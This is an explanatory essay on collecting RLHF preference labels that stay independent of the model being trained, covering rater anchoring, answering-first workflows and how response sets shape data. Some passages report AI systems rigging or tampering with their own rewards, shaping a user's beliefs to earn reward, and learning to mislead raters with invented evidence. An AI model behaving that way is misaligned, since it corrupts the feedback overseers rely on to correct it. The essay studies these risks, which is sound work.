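# Collecting human feedback that stays independent of the model being trained

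## How a model comes to influence the feedback it is trained on

Developers train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then to imitate good answers that people have written. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers the model has produced and pick the better ones. Developers rely on RLHF because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can recognise one next to a worse one.

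Developers treat these picks as evidence of what people want. That evidence is weaker if the model helped produce it, which can happen through the answers the model supplies, the software people use to rate them, or the habits people have formed by using chatbots. Feedback is independent of the model when these influences haven't changed a person's judgment. Keeping feedback independent costs money and sometimes reduces accuracy, so developers need to know why they want it.

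### From one comparison to a trained model

A rater is someone a developer pays or asks to judge a model's responses, and preference data record which response each rater judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's response. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that a model can learn from a comparison even when both responses are wrong.

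No set of comparisons covers every answer a model might give. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to score responses as raters would. Usually this means taking a language model and swapping its final layer for one that outputs a single number. The training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

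P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Raters should therefore pick A in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because, as Lambert shows in *Reward Modeling*, only the difference matters. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, which here is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all the records.

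The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Because the model's responses change during training, developers prefer to collect comparisons in rounds, using responses from the current version (called on-policy responses). Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, with weekly batches over six weeks, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. AI models now supply some of the judgments too, and the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

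### Four routes from the model to the label

One way a model can influence its feedback is through the responses it writes. If it writes its best answers in a particular political tone, raters who choose for quality will keep choosing that tone. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately produced this pattern in the laboratory.

The rating screen is another: the software highlights response A as the suggested choice, and a rater who was undecided accepts it.

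Raters may also use their own AI tools, for example by pasting both responses into a chatbot and submitting the chatbot's choice. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors working to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI in that work.

A model can also influence feedback through exposure, the contact a rater had with AI output before the job began. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for two years may expect headings and a closing offer of help, and may mark down a plain answer that has neither.

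Developers have different degrees of control over these routes. The developer designs the rating screen and can remove suggestions from it immediately. Keeping raters away from chatbots while they work requires their cooperation, or surveillance. Instructions can't undo exposure that happened before the developer met the rater. A team that claims its feedback is independent should therefore always say which route it means, because raters who see no suggestions on the screen may still be consulting a chatbot while they work.

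### Changing the model and keeping the question

Independence needs a testable definition, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) provides most of one. It borrows the language of medical trials, in which each patient has one outcome with the drug and another without it, but the doctor sees only one. Here the prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the rater's label is the outcome. In principle, each rater has a label for every comparison they might have been shown.

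To define influence, hold the prompt and both responses fixed and vary the model instead. Let Y = 1 mean that the rater prefers response A. Write Y(m) for the label the rater would give with model m present on the route in question, and Y(m′) for the label the same rater would give with a different model there, or none. The influence of m, relative to m′, is

P(Y(m) = 1) − P(Y(m′) = 1)

and the label is independent of the model through that route if changing the model would not change it.

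In a hypothetical example, a developer shows one comparison to 200 raters and randomly selects 100 of them to see the model's suggestion that A is better. Of those who see it, 72 choose A, compared with 58 of those who don't. The estimated influence is the difference between the two shares, 0.14. The reward model learns from these shares. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 58% share corresponds to a score difference of 0.32 and a 72% share to 0.94, so the suggestion nearly triples A's apparent lead.

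The random assignment is essential because a rater can judge a given pair for the first time only once. Without it, differences between raters can be mistaken for effects of the model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts. These experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do, so a reward model fitted to their choices may score jargon higher than other people would. The problem is worse for the exposure route, because heavy chatbot users probably differ from non-users in age, occupation and other ways, and no developer can randomly assign people to two years of chatbot use.

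The choice of m′ also matters. If two models both push raters towards long answers, replacing one with the other will change few labels, and the measured influence will be close to zero. Models do share tendencies of this kind. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had people, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 assign themes to 200 excerpts from recorded community conversations. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a labeller misses themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and Llama 0.44, but the two models scored 0.62 against each other. Comparing a model with no model at all is the stricter test, and it is easy to arrange on the rating screen.

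### Why the responses need separate treatment

The definition keeps both responses fixed, so it excludes the influence the model has on feedback by writing them. It has to exclude this because a rater's judgment should depend on the answer, and a label that stayed the same whatever the model wrote would be useless for training. A developer also can't avoid the model's influence by collecting judgments on text the model didn't write, because the reward model has to score the kind of answers this model gives. Lambert cites evidence that on-policy data are particularly important for effective training.

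The term model influence therefore covers suggestions, tools and earlier exposure. The responses pose a different problem because they determine which comparisons raters can make. Raters who have never used a chatbot, and who work without suggestions or tools, could label a badly chosen set of pairs independently, and the reward model would still learn the wrong preferences. The remedy is to choose the pairs differently, since protecting the raters better would not help.

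### The uninfluenceable learner

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) offers a formal precursor to the idea of feedback that a system cannot steer. It studies an artificial agent that learns what its goal should be while already acting on it. The paper defines the learning process as uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change, so that the agent can discover its goal but cannot choose it.

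Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who cannot decide between banking and medicine, asks one parent, and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier goal and earns 10 points, while medicine earns 1. If the parents agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks, and the child learns a fact that was already settled. That process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who wants points asks the mother. The choice of parent then determines the career, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

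A case between these two bears directly on the influence formula. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. It is normally rewarded when its own side wins, but before the toss it may swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the swap changes nothing on average. But after the swap the agent has every reason to lose, which is much easier than winning.

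Influence on labels can go undetected in the same way. If half the raters prefer A unaided and a confusing screen reversed every judgment, half would still prefer A and the formula would return zero. More realistically, suggestions that favour A on some items and B on others can cancel out when a developer averages over the whole dataset. Recording whether the rater chose the response the model favoured, instead of whether the rater chose A, prevents this cancellation.

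Armstrong and colleagues also propose a repair. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. It can simply write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. Setting m′ to "no model" applies the same counterfactual to a rater's label. However, they caution that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. RLHF in repeated rounds, with developers revising the instructions as they go, looks very much like such a process. It probably can't be made completely uninfluenceable, which is a good reason to measure influence one route at a time.

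### An independent label can be wrong

A label's independence from the model is different from its quality, though the two are easy to confuse. Labels from a rater who clicks at random are worthless even though no model influenced them, and a rater who copies a model's correct suggestion produces a correct label despite the influence.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), requiring people to judge without AI help made the data worse. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. On 1,918 sentences, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The best method, at 91.3%, used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people, who saw search results and quotations that the AI had selected. When unaided raters replaced those people,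 accuracy fell to 89.3%.

The effect of the AI's help depended on what raters were shown. On sentences where the AI was unsure, showing its reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence also improved accuracy when the AI was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Practice helped too, and in a later wave, unaided raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy. By then, though, that pool had supplied raters for a series of experiments with AI assistance, so the later labels were not free of earlier exposure to it, even though the raters saw no suggestions on the screen.

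All these figures depend on there being a right answer. When raters are asked which of two condolence letters is kinder, there is no reference label outside human judgment. Jain and colleagues remark that people are by definition more accurate than any AI on matters of human preference. People sometimes judge better after good advice, and the advised judgment is the one they would stand by. But a developer who has only the advised judgments can't tell whether raters used the advice to form their own judgment or simply adopted it.

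### What independence is good for

The most practical use of independent feedback is detecting drift, the gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from what people want. Developers check for drift by comparing the model with human labels, and the check fails if the labels have moved with the model. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's output scored 0.47 against labels from people working unaided, while the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions. A team with only the second set of labels would have believed that GPT-4 was a good labeller.

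Independent labels also make people useful as a second opinion. The combined system in the fact-checking study worked because people and the AI tended to fail on different sentences. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Raters who had adopted the AI's verdicts would not have improved on its accuracy.

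Over many rounds, training can also reward a model for shaping people's tastes, if those tastes in turn shape the next model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first Bob objects, and the system loses 100 points. Exposure turns him into a believer, and from then on every conspiracy theory earns 100. Over any run longer than two steps, a system that maximises reward from Bob's reactions at the time will convert him. Fitting a reward model to Bob beforehand and keeping it fixed avoids this, but a reward model fitted after the conversion will reward his new taste. The example is invented and does not establish that chatbots have changed raters' tastes on any such scale, but it shows why the date of a judgment can matter as much as the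 conditions under which the rater gave it.

None of this matters much when a program can check the answer, because the developer can then do without both the rater and the reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes replacing the reward model with a verification function, so that the language model earns a reward only when its response is verifiably correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because flattery doesn't affect a program that runs tests. This is possible for mathematics, code and retrieval but mostly not for open-ended helpfulness, and many tasks contain some of each. A test suite can establish that a program runs, for example, but a rater still has to judge whether the accompanying explanation would make sense to a beginner.

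## Asking for a judgment before any model output is shown

An unaided judgment is one that a rater gives before seeing any model output or suggestion on the item. Asking for it first is the easiest way to protect it from a model's suggestions, because once the software has saved the answer, nothing shown afterwards can alter it. This doesn't undo the influence of years of chatbot use on the rater, and the developer still has to turn the judgment into something a model can learn from.

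### Four ways to ask first

A developer can ask people what they want before giving them anything to rate. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants filled in a survey before they talked to any model. One open question began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave" and gave them two to five sentences to describe the traits the AI should always show, the behaviour they didn't want, and any changes they would like between settings such as professional help and storytelling. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised models that draws on the same data, calls each answer a "constitution". The whole survey, with about 20 questions, took a median of 13 minutes, or roughly £2 a person at PRISM's rate of £9 an hour.

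Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed all 1,500 answers. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of people asked for (49%), and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a rater can't express by picking one of two responses. But the answers averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what people happened to be thinking about that day, including things they had recently seen in the media.

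Someone has to apply a participant's principle to decide which of two responses it favors. Suppose a participant asked for truthfulness, and response A cites an official source while response B also reports a dissenting view. If a model decides which response is more truthful, the label depends on the model's reading of a word that a person wrote unaided. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a small version of this problem when they sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. A language model also sorted the answers, and the main human coder saw its results before doing the full pass. The coder later noticed that they had become more alert to requests for obedience. A second person, who had not seen the model's results, agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.49 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Agreement between human and model on the same sample was higher, at 0.55,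 but some of that may be because the first coder had seen the model's results. A developer who uses a model to apply participants' principles should at least have some participants apply their own to real pairs, and compare the labels.

Raters can also write criteria for a single prompt before they read the responses. If a tenant asks a chatbot how to complain about a broken boiler, for example, the rater might write that a good answer should help with a letter, mention the landlord's legal duties and stay polite. The rater then reads the responses and marks which criteria each one meets. This gives the developer a checklist as well as a preference, and a fluent response is less likely to set the standard by which it is judged. But raters can't foresee every criterion that matters. One response may warn that a faulty boiler can leak carbon monoxide, which matters far more than politeness.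 Raters should be free to add criteria after reading, as long as the software records which ones came later. The model influences the judgment again if it drafts the criteria, adds to a short list or does the marking.

A third option is for the rater to write a complete answer. The developer can train a model to imitate it, or use it as a reference for scoring the model's own answers. This is the most expensive of the four methods, and the results may be worse than what the model would have written. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models handle health conversations, some physicians wrote ideal answers without seeing any model answers, and others started from answers by OpenAI's models. The unaided answers scored lower. Physicians improved on the answers of models from 2024, but when they started from the answers of models from April 2025, their versions scored no better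 than the originals. Physicians had written the scoring criteria, but a language model applied them, so even the unaided answers' scores depended on a model's judgment.

Finally, the rater can read both responses, choose one, and lock the choice before any AI advice appears. The software saves this provisional rating, reveals the advice, and records the final rating in a separate field. The provisional rating goes into the preference data without any matching or scoring, and the difference between the two ratings measures the effect of the advice. This method protects less than writing criteria or an answer beforehand, because the rater has already read both model responses and is shielded only from the advice. It is the only one of the four methods that researchers have tested in more than a few experiments, mostly with doctors.

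### How far advice moves a judgment

Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen first on the judgment that follows. PRISM's designers had it in mind when they gave participants a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and hid the numbers underneath. When the anchor is a piece of advice, and the person has already given an answer without it, researchers can measure the pull with the weight of advice:

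weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a rater gives a response 4 out of 10, the AI advises 8, and the rater settles on 6. The rater moved 2 of the 4 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the rater ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. Moving away from the advice, from 4 to 3, gives −0.25. If the advice equals the first rating, the formula divides by zero and the item has to be excluded.

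Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied a version of this measure to 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The mean weight was 0.51. In a regression that predicted the assisted estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's, the expert's had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. This is probably relevant to projects that pay raters by the item, since that also encourages them to work quickly.

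Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of one half is roughly rational, though people usually give it only about 30%. But the advice did some harm here. The experts' estimates of the tumour share had to fall on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong one, and in 29, from the wrong side to the correct one.

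The 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that divides the distance a person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the advice. This variant ignores direction, so the rater who went from 4 to 3 when the AI said 8 scores +0.17, compared with −0.25 on the original formula. People's estimates also vary from one fortnight to the next, and no expert repeated the images without the AI, so the figure includes this ordinary variation. The regression accounts for direction, but a second careful look at the same image would move an expert's estimate towards an accurate AI estimate even if the expert hadn't looked at the AI's answer. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have separated these effects from the AI's influence.

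Weight of advice also requires ratings on a numerical scale. When raters choose between A and B, the nearest equivalent is the share of disagreements with the model in which they switch to its choice.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the locked provisional answer with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Earlier experts had disagreed about many of the images. An AI tool showed a confidence level for each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven of the radiologists used a one-step workflow, in which they saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight used a two-step workflow, in which they recorded a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could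 then revise their diagnosis.

The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most images, which the radiologists could see without advice. When the AI had flagged a finding, the one-step group reported it 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%. The study had too few radiologists to be confident in either difference (one-sided p-values of 0.04 and 0.07).

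Better evidence comes from findings close to the 60% cut-off. Only those above it were marked with a triangle, although the AI was almost equally confident about those just below. In the one-step group, the share of findings that radiologists reported rose from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. In the two-step group, it rose from 25% to 40%. The two-step radiologists had decided before any triangle appeared and hardly revised afterwards, so most of their rise must reflect real differences between the images. The one-step group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a fair estimate of the triangle's effect.

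The two-step group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had first disagreed with the AI, so their final answers were almost the same as their unaided ones. They agreed with the AI less often than the one-step group did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On findings that experts usually agree about, the one-step group was more accurate when the AI was correct (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was mistaken (62% against 66%). These effects nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 91% in the one-step group and 90% in the two-step group, while the AI alone scored 94%.

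The AI's advice had the most influence on non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, the one-step group reported it 76% of the time and the two-step group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical diagnoses. If so, people paid a few pence per rating to judge chatbot answers probably behave more like the radiologists did on non-urgent findings.

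Both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow people down. But radiologists in the two-step group found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the one-step group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work.

Radiologists in the one-step group agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49. Raters who all see the same advice will agree more even if the advice is wrong, so this result could easily mislead developers, who often take agreement between raters as a sign of good labels.

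### Does answering first improve the final answer?

Experiments on accuracy have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues summarise three earlier ones with lay participants. Green and Chen found that making people commit to a prediction first marginally improved their final predictions. Buçinca and colleagues found that it made people rely less on wrong advice. Fogliato and two other co-authors found no difference.

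The strongest result in favour of asking first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, in which Yin, Ngiam and Tan had physicians think aloud while making diagnoses. Physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate. Those who diagnosed first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

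*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same advantage. The researchers gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than the group that answered first. Clinicians who answered first did use the AI's advice, and their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

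In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists reading prostate scans diagnosed 75 cases alone and then saw the AI's diagnosis. When it contradicted theirs, they switched only 20.4% of the time, and they were right in only 44.4% of the cases where they overruled it. At least a month later, the same radiologists read 100 cases with the AI's diagnosis in view from the start, and followed it slightly more often. On the 50 cases that appeared in both rounds, their final accuracy was about the same whether they had answered first (65.7%) or not (64.7%). The second round also began with a report on how each radiologist and the AI had performed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of answering first.

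The quality of the AI's advice helps explain why these experiments disagree. People who have committed to an answer tend to keep it, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. The net effect therefore depends on how good the AI is and whether people can tell when it is right. When the AI outperforms the experts, those who keep their first answers in the two-step workflow will look stubborn, and this will happen more often as models improve.

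For preference data, though, the developer can train on the provisional rating and ignore the final one, so it doesn't matter whether raters use the advice well. Skipping the final rating may also save time. Chen and colleagues' radiologists took a median of 123 seconds a case alone, 145 seconds when they then reviewed the AI's verdict, and 116 seconds when they saw the verdict from the start. The review accounted for most of the extra time compared with showing the verdict from the start. A developer who wants only unaided labels can leave the review out, or keep it for a small share of items to measure the AI's influence.

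Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that a group improves more on the AI's accuracy when its members commit to their own answers first. After the eight radiologists reviewed the AI's verdicts, their majority vote was right on 73.3% of cases, compared with 69.3% for the AI and 68.0% for a vote of their unaided diagnoses. In the later round, when they saw the AI's verdict from the start, their majority vote was right on 75% of cases and the AI on 76%. The two rounds used partly different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people sharing more of the AI's mistakes when they see its answer first.

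If the developer wants to compare the two opinions, the model must not see the rater's answer either. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, in a sample of 58 cases its analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A rater who then sees the AI agree may gain confidence from agreement that partly reflects their own answer. The developer can avoid this by generating the advice before the rater answers, or at least by leaving the answer out of the prompt.

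### Is there a preference to protect?

All of these experiments concern questions with right answers. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a tumour has either noticed something it missed or made a mistake. But a rater choosing between two chatbot answers to a question they had never thought about may have no settled preference, in which case locking in their first answer may protect nothing of value.

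*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives this objection some support. Fifty raters each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of these choices, each rater was shown the response they had rejected, told they had selected it, and asked why it was better. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch choice blindness. Raters noticed 18 of the 200 switches. One rater had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

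The raters may still have had preferences. In 34.5% of the switched cases, the reasons they wrote fitted the response they had originally chosen. In 21% the reasons fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% they were too vague to fit either. AI models sorted the reasons, with manual checks. The page showed only one response, with no letter to identify it, whereas Wu points out that professional platforms often keep both responses in view. Every switch also came after the rater had chosen, and failing to recognise a response a few minutes later doesn't make the original label worse.

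The experiment is a reason to ask raters for their criteria before they choose, because the reasons they write afterward are weak evidence of why they chose. Wu suggests something similar. Asking raters to confirm an earlier choice is also nearly useless, because many will confirm whatever choice they are told they made. The software has to save the first rating because raters can't be relied on to remember it.

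Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the more general case in *Position*, using two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer someone gives without having an opinion, because the question demands one. A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording or the day. To find examples, they looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person rated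 a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given identical exchanges very different ratings. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent. Four in five of the repeated ratings in PRISM stayed within 15 points of each other. Participants rated up to four responses at a time, so a greeting could have received a 10 because it was duller than the responses shown with it. Ghafouri and colleagues say that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably rest on stable preferences. They leave open how common the problem is elsewhere and whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

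Suppose the objection is right about some pair of responses, and none of 100 raters has a view about it. If they work unaided, about half will pick A, and the reward model will reasonably learn that the two responses are about equally good. Now suppose the raters first see a suggestion in favour of A, and 30% of those who would have picked B go along with it. A's share rises to 65%, so the reward model learns a preference that no rater held, equal to a score difference of 0.62 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Asking 10,000 raters instead of 100 would make this worse, because the developer would become more confident in the result even though averaging over more raters reduces only random variation and not the bias from the suggestion.

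The case for asking first holds even when people don't have settled preferences. If anything, it is stronger then, because someone without a view has little basis for resisting a suggestion. An unaided judgment may still depend on the wording of the question, the order of the responses or the rater's mood, but it doesn't depend on the model's opinion of which response is better. That is the only one of these influences that would turn the feedback into a copy of the model's views.

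Pairs on which people have weak preferences also matter a good deal in training. Wu trained reward models after deliberately reversing some of the labels in the data. For the smaller of two models, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, while reversing those on the clearest 30% changed it on 23%. Accuracy on the test set, the usual check, may not reveal such damage. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed at random.

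Developers can measure how stable their raters' preferences are by asking some questions twice, a few weeks apart, without showing any model output. This provides the baseline that the pathology experiment lacked. If raters reverse 12% of their choices with no advice, and 20% after a model disagrees with them, then the model's influence is closer to 8 points than to 20. Developers can also offer a "no preference" button so that raters without a view don't have to invent one.

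## Choosing which responses raters compare

Preference data can reflect the habits of the model being trained even when nothing influences the rater's judgment, because that model has usually written every response the rater compares. The rater's choice gives no information about answers the model never writes, and the label records which answer the rater preferred but not why.

### A menu written by the model

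Some people who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious rater will pick the better of two secular replies, and the data won't record that they wanted a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and point out that survey researchers have long known how much the options offered affect the result.

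The researchers also measured how narrow a range of values models' responses cover. About 15,000 people in five countries each saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses apiece. The researchers had picked three of the four to differ in values, for example from traditional and religious to secular, or from emphasising security to emphasising self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely along both scales. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. Nearly all the English answers were secular and favoured self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to one prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time.

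In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe a way to check which preferences a set of response pairs can measure before paying anyone to label it. They distinguish these preferences, which concern features that differ between the two responses, from the ones raters express by choosing. Their software searches for recurring differences within pairs, and a language model describes each one in words. They compared PRISM with a newer dataset, Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. On abortion, for example, responses with substantive information won 11 percentage points more often. This shows that people wanted an answer, but it is little evidence of which values they wanted the answer to reflect.

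### When a habit comes with the better answer

Comparisons don't record why raters preferred an answer, so if a model's better answers share an irrelevant habit, the reward model may learn to reward that habit. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering, although it can happen without the model planning it.

To study it, they built a model whose answers were better when they contained the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they paired the best answer (chosen) with the worst (rejected). Only the chosen answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. So when just one answer in a pair contained "AI", that answer won more than 99% of the time.

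When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings learned roughly the opposite preference, giving the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs. When the language model then trained on those scores, the share of its answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues also mixed far fewer such pairs into ordinary preference data, trained new reward models, and used these to pick the best of several answers. With 5% of such pairs, the habit grew about as much as it had with the original data. The growth also depended on how much better the answers with the word were. When they were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but when they were no better, their share did not rise.

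Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem. Four reward models from other developers all preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. But when they were used to pick the best of several answers, they still chose answers with the word more often as the number of answers grew, because the good answers contained it. Perfectly neutral raters would have had the same difficulty, since the model rarely gave them a good answer without the word. The biased data also increased use of the word even in two models that had no link between the word and quality. After training on a reward model fitted to those data, their use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%.

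Collecting fresh comparisons over several rounds eventually suppressed the word, but mainly because both answers in most of the new pairs contained it by then. The model's answers also improved more slowly. Three reward models designed to resist misleading features did no better. Two kept the word's share to 0.59 and 0.67 but lost much of the improvement in quality, and with the third the share reached 1.0.

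These results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The researchers engineered the correlation, using a very wide gap in quality, and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. An ordinary model's habits are probably less closely tied to quality, so the weaker version of the experiment would be the better guide. Most labels, including those used in the main training runs, also came from GPT-4.1. As a check, 20 people picked the best and worst answers to a shared set of 1,000 prompts. The word appeared only in the best answer in 36.05% of their pairs, and only in the worst answer in 1.31%. Their choices were much the same as GPT-4.1's.

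### Wrong answers that raters accept

Persuasiveness in an answer is more worrying, because it affects the judgment that is supposed to detect it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and they judged work from models before and after RLHF. The models got hardly any better at the tasks, but people approved of their work more often. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

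The result now looks much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story, and that the language model saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

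Wen's team replied, in the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, that many developers cut long inputs short and that people with little time can't check a long text either. That fairly describes much rating work, but it means the experiment tests what happens when nobody can check the answer, which is a narrower finding than the title suggests. The practical lesson is to give both the rater and the reward model the material they need to check a response.

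People also resist wrong answers somewhat, but not enough. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to an assistant that argued for either a true or a false answer. Those who never learned whether they had been right accepted the true answer 81% of the time and the false one 48% of the time. Most preference raters also never learn which response was correct. When the advice came as short hints instead of conversation, feedback reduced reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%.

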